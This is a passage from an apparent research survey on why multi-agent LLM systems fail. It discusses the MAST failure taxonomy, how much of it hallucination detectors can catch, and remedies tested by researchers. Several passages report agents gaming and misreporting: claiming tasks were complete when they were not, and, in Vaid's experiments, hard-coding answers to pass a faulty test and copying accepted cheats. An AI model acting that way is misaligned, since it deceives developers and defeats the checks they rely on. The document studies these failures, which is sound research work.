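| The method improves the score | Repeat the experiment several times | Whether the method is new |
| The design suits the purpose | None | Everything |

A check also has to test the delivered file itself. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered was different from every version it had run. A log search for a successful run would have found one from an earlier version and confirmed the claim. In all nine unsupported reports in this part of the study, the agent claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion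 or failure, which suggests that a developer with little time should check claims of success first.

Tests can miss errors that nobody thought to check for. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to verify item by item that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that 10 out of 10 tasks were in place. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address, the program failed because the database lacked the necessary column. Running the feature once would have exposed the error, but the agent evidently hadn't done so. The next section discusses how agents can also pass tests by cheating, without making any false statement.

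Agents often write the tests as well as the code, and then both can contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose the hotel's developer asks for a program that cancels bookings whose deposit is late. The agent assumes a deposit is late if it reaches the bank after 1 May, and writes tests to match. The hotel's policy is to count the day the guest sent the money. The code compiles, every test passes and the log supports every sentence of the report, but the program will cancel the booking of a guest who paid on 30 April through a slow bank. Someone would notice the mistake only by comparing the tests with the hotel's policy, which may not be written down anywhere the agent can read.

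## MAST: multi-agent failures that hallucination detectors do not look for

An agent that cheats on its tests can truthfully report that they all passed. A hallucination detector would find nothing wrong with the report, and many other failures of agent teams also involve no false statement. One way to estimate how many is to go through MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

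### How Cemri and colleagues built the list

Experts read about 150 traces (records of whole runs) without a preset list of errors to look for. They noted what had gone wrong and grouped similar failures until further reading turned up no new kinds. Three of them labelled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, far above the 0.46 between Trajel's judge and its reviewers. But the annotators had worked out the definitions together, so newcomers would probably agree less.

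OpenAI's o1 then labelled all 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company, and AppWorld, whose agents operate simulated phone apps. Agreement between o1 and the experts was 0.77 (kappa). The frequencies below therefore come mostly from an LLM judge, though a fairly good one, and the agents ran on models that are now old.

| Group | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share of failures |
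|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task | The agents ignore a requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying a role | An agent does another agent's job | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| | Lost history | An agent forgets recent exchanges | 2.8% |
| | Missed stopping condition | The agents carry on when they should stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | The agents start again and lose their progress | 2.2% |
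| | Failure to ask | An agent proceeds despite unclear information | 6.8% |
| | Derailment | The agents drift away from the goal | 7.4% |
| | Withheld information | An agent keeps back something others need | 0.85% |
| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent does something other than what it reasoned | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The agents stop before the work is done | 6.2% |
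| | Missing or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result and gets it wrong | 9.1% |

In one system-design failure, ChatDev's task was to write a two-player chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4". Its agents wrote a game that required the coordinates of the starting and finishing squares instead.

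In an AppWorld trace, a supervisor agent tried to log in to an account through a phone agent. The phone agent had information that the username had to be a phone number but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor didn't ask, so the logins kept failing. This misalignment between agents combines withheld information with a failure to ask.

In an example from the third group, the agent that reviewed a ChatDev chess program checked that the code compiled but not that the game followed the rules of chess.

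None of the three failures depends on a false statement. The reviewer could truthfully have reported that the code compiled.

### Which failures contain a false statement

This section sorts MAST's failure modes by whether a hallucination detector could find them. MAST does not sort them this way, so the classification relies on an interpretation of its definitions, and another reader might place several of the modes differently.

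| What reveals the failure | Modes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the facts or the agent's own actions contradict | Incorrect verification, reasoning–action mismatch | 22.3% |
| A comparison with the task, role or workflow | Disobeying the task, disobeying a role, missed stopping condition, derailment, missing or incomplete verification | 41.3% |
| Something repeated, lost, ignored or left out, with no false statement | Step repetition, lost history, conversation reset, failure to ask, withheld information, ignored input, premature termination | 36.5% |

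Incorrect verification is the clearest case in the first row, because an agent that approves faulty work has usually said something false about it. Reasoning–action mismatch is more doubtful. Suppose the hotel's bookings agent writes that it will check the bank data first, but calls the cancellation tool instead. The agent stated a plan, which isn't true or false in the way that a statement about a bank balance is. But its action contradicts the plan, so a detector that compared each thought with the next action could catch the mismatch. Without reasoning–action mismatch, the first row falls to 9.1%.

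Two modes in the last row could be counted in the first. Cemri and colleagues' example of premature termination includes an agent's false claim to have made an edit, which a detector could have found. But the mode doesn't require such a claim, since the agents could have stopped just as early without making it. An agent that fails to ask for clarification may invent a missing date, which would be an unsupported statement, but it may also choose the first of two matching bookings without saying so. Counting both modes in full would raise the first row to 35.3%.

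Hallucination in the ordinary sense therefore accounts for between a tenth and a third of the failures in MAST. These are shares of failures, not runs. One run can contain several failures, and a detector needs to catch only one of them to flag the run.

The hotel's payments agent left out the warning about the bank data and also reported that the data were complete. If it had only left out the warning and passed on the list of bookings, its message could have been true, but the planner would probably still have ordered the cancellation. A checker could detect the omission only by comparing the message with the search result and judging that the planner needed the warning.

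*LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring teams of agents, links hallucination to a different set of modes: conversation reset, derailment and reasoning–action mismatch. These add up to 22.8%, almost the same total, but only reasoning–action mismatch appears in the first row above. The difference arises partly because *LumiMAS* links modes to the kinds of fault that can cause them. A false belief can derail a task, but so can many other things, and the derailment need not contain a false sentence.

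MAST also leaves out some failures that a hallucination detector would catch, such as an agent getting a fact wrong. *MAADBench* (2026), a test of anomaly detection in agent teams, had to add categories for reasoning errors, for agents that follow a misleading clue and for errors that spread from an earlier failure.

MAST's gaps are larger in software that people maintain. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures reported on GitHub into 65 types, and about 63% of the cases belonged to types without a MAST counterpart. The researchers also examined 50 cases individually and judged that MAST could not describe 39 of them. MAST's percentages therefore cover only the failures on its list, and hallucination may make up a larger or smaller share of agent failures in general.

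More failures arise when agents belong to different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that keep their own private information. Some of their failures, such as no agent discovering that another has a needed ability, have no equivalent in MAST. Three MAST modes (step repetition, lost history and conversation reset) assume a shared process and have no counterpart in that study's list.

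### What better prompts, roles and checks changed

Cemri and colleagues tried to prevent some of these failures by changing the systems. In ChatDev, they rewrote the role descriptions so that a junior agent couldn't end a discussion on its own. They then changed the workflow so that it kept returning to earlier stages until the agent playing the chief technology officer was satisfied with the reviews or it reached a fixed limit.

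The original system completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). The new roles raised this to 11 (34.4%) and the new workflow to 13 (40.6%). The improvement is substantial, but with so few tasks it could be due to chance. On HumanEval, an older set of short coding problems, the success rate was already 89.6% and rose only to 91.5%.

The researchers also tested two changes to AG2, a multi-agent framework, on 200 mathematics problems. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt that included a section on verification raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. A new team with a solver, a coder and a verifier reached only 85.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from 84.25% to about 89%.

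None of these gains involved a hallucination detector, although the verifiers did some of the same work. Many failures also remained after the changes, and ChatDev still failed 19 of its 32 tasks. Cemri and colleagues argue that small corrections to prompts are not enough and that teams need deeper structural changes to be reliable.

Developers can also give the list of failures to an agent while it works. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent reviewed its recent steps at set points. It solved 60% of its tasks when it wrote free-form criticism, 68% when it used the MAST modes and 70% when it used a list generated from its own earlier traces. The test set has 50 tasks, so the last two results differ by one task.

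The generated lists differ greatly between kinds of work. Lists for six domains had an average overlap of 0.14, where 1 means identical. For example, a general list would miss the mistake of using a greedy strategy, which takes the best-looking option at each step, on a programming problem that requires comparing whole sequences of choices.

### The same modes in newer models

In a February 2026 study published by Hugging Face, IBM and members of the MAST team applied the list to more recent models. They used the 310 IT fault-finding traces mentioned in the section on Trajel. The traces came from one kind of agent running on three models, so they provide little evidence about how agents work together. However, they show that several of the "multi-agent" modes also occur when an agent works alone.

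| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect verification, failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification, successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| Lost history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

The figures for incorrect verification come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to the same three models. As a yes-or-no predictor of failure, incorrect verification would have an AUROC of 0.76 for Gemini, 0.70 for Kimi and 0.72 for GPT-OSS. Some of this link with failure is true by definition, since an agent that declares success in a failed run must have checked its work badly or not at all.

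Still, the result is more encouraging for hallucination detection than the 9.1% in the original data. Most failed runs contained an incorrect verification, so a detector that reliably caught false claims of success could flag many of them, though often only after whatever caused the failure had happened. The section on AgentHallu covers the separate problem of finding that cause.

Step repetition was much less informative. It appeared in over 90% of Kimi's successful runs, because an engineer often has to query the same measurement several times to check whether a repair worked. A monitor that stopped every repetition would interrupt a lot of sound work.

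*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used MAST to label failed runs by agents that could consult a stronger model. Verification failures were still common on coding tasks. When something other than the agent decided when to consult the stronger model, ignoring advice also became a substantial source of failure.

### Copying an accepted cheat

Agents can also break a rule and describe the result truthfully. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on how it spreads between agents. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

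Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. Suppose the program should double a number, but the test expects an input of 3 to give 7. Correct code would fail, but an agent could pass by adding a line that returns 7 whenever the input is 3. The instructions prohibited this and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified.

When a cheating agent reports that "all visible tests pass", the report is true, so a detector that compared it with the log would find the successful test run and confirm the claim.

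Agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, the record labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents shown that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not shown the sentence.

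Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the effect isn't common to every model.

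The cheats were easy to detect by other means. After Vaid revised it, a program that examined the code and test results flagged them with a precision of at least 0.99 in most of the early experiments. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, although nearly all of the cheats were labeled "rejected". The record still contained code that passed a test honest code could not pass. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

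Agents copied cheats more often once the cheats had been accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well only before acceptance. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%).

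In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. On one problem, the overall share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

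Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The results are strong evidence that some current models copy cheats under these conditions, but they don't establish how often models do so in ordinary work.

### How wide "hallucination" should be

Some researchers would call many of these failures hallucinations. Lin and colleagues define agent hallucinations as "fictitious or erroneous operations" and include steps that are missing, irrelevant to the task or in the wrong order. They argue that an agent's mistakes are more than errors of language because they can pass through several stages of its work and have physical consequences. Badave and colleagues also treat skipped steps and wrong roles as hallucinations, and Liu and colleagues include missing tool calls in AgentHallu.

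The wider use has a practical advantage. A hotel guest who loses a room doesn't care whether an agent misreported the payment check or skipped it, so a developer has reason to watch for both. The two can also have the same cause, as when an agent skips a check because it wrongly inferred that another agent had done it.

But the wider use of the term makes results hard to interpret. Hallucination accounts for about 64% of the failures in MAST if departures from the task, role or workflow count as well as false statements, but only 9% if the term is limited to incorrect verification. A claim that a detector catches most hallucinations could therefore mean that it catches most failures or very few. These failures also need different remedies. A step counter can stop a loop, and access controls can keep an agent within its role, but neither would reveal that a report is false.

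Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built AgentHallu, defend a narrower use of the term "hallucination" in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They count an output as a hallucination if it expresses at least one claim that is false in a stated reference world, which could be a document, a database or the current state of a web page. Whoever runs the test must also state what information was available to the model and which source takes precedence if two conflict.

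In their example, a user tells an agent to click "Submit" on a payment form that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. An agent that tries to click a Submit button is hallucinating, because it has a false belief about the page. If the agent sees the page correctly, choosing a poor action is a planning error, and ignoring the goal is a failure to follow instructions.

This definition would distinguish the false report at the hotel from a skipped check, but it treats a claim that nobody can verify as unknown, not as a hallucination. The anomaly reported in Trajel's chiller run might have been real, so the most important claim in that answer might not count as a hallucination even though the agent had no evidence for it.

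The boundary is also somewhat unclear, because the definition covers claims implied by actions. Clicking a missing button implies that the button exists. By the same reasoning, repeating a finished search might imply that the agent believes it hasn't searched yet, which would make step repetition a hallucination. But the agent may equally well have been checking whether the result had changed, and the log often doesn't contain enough information to tell which.
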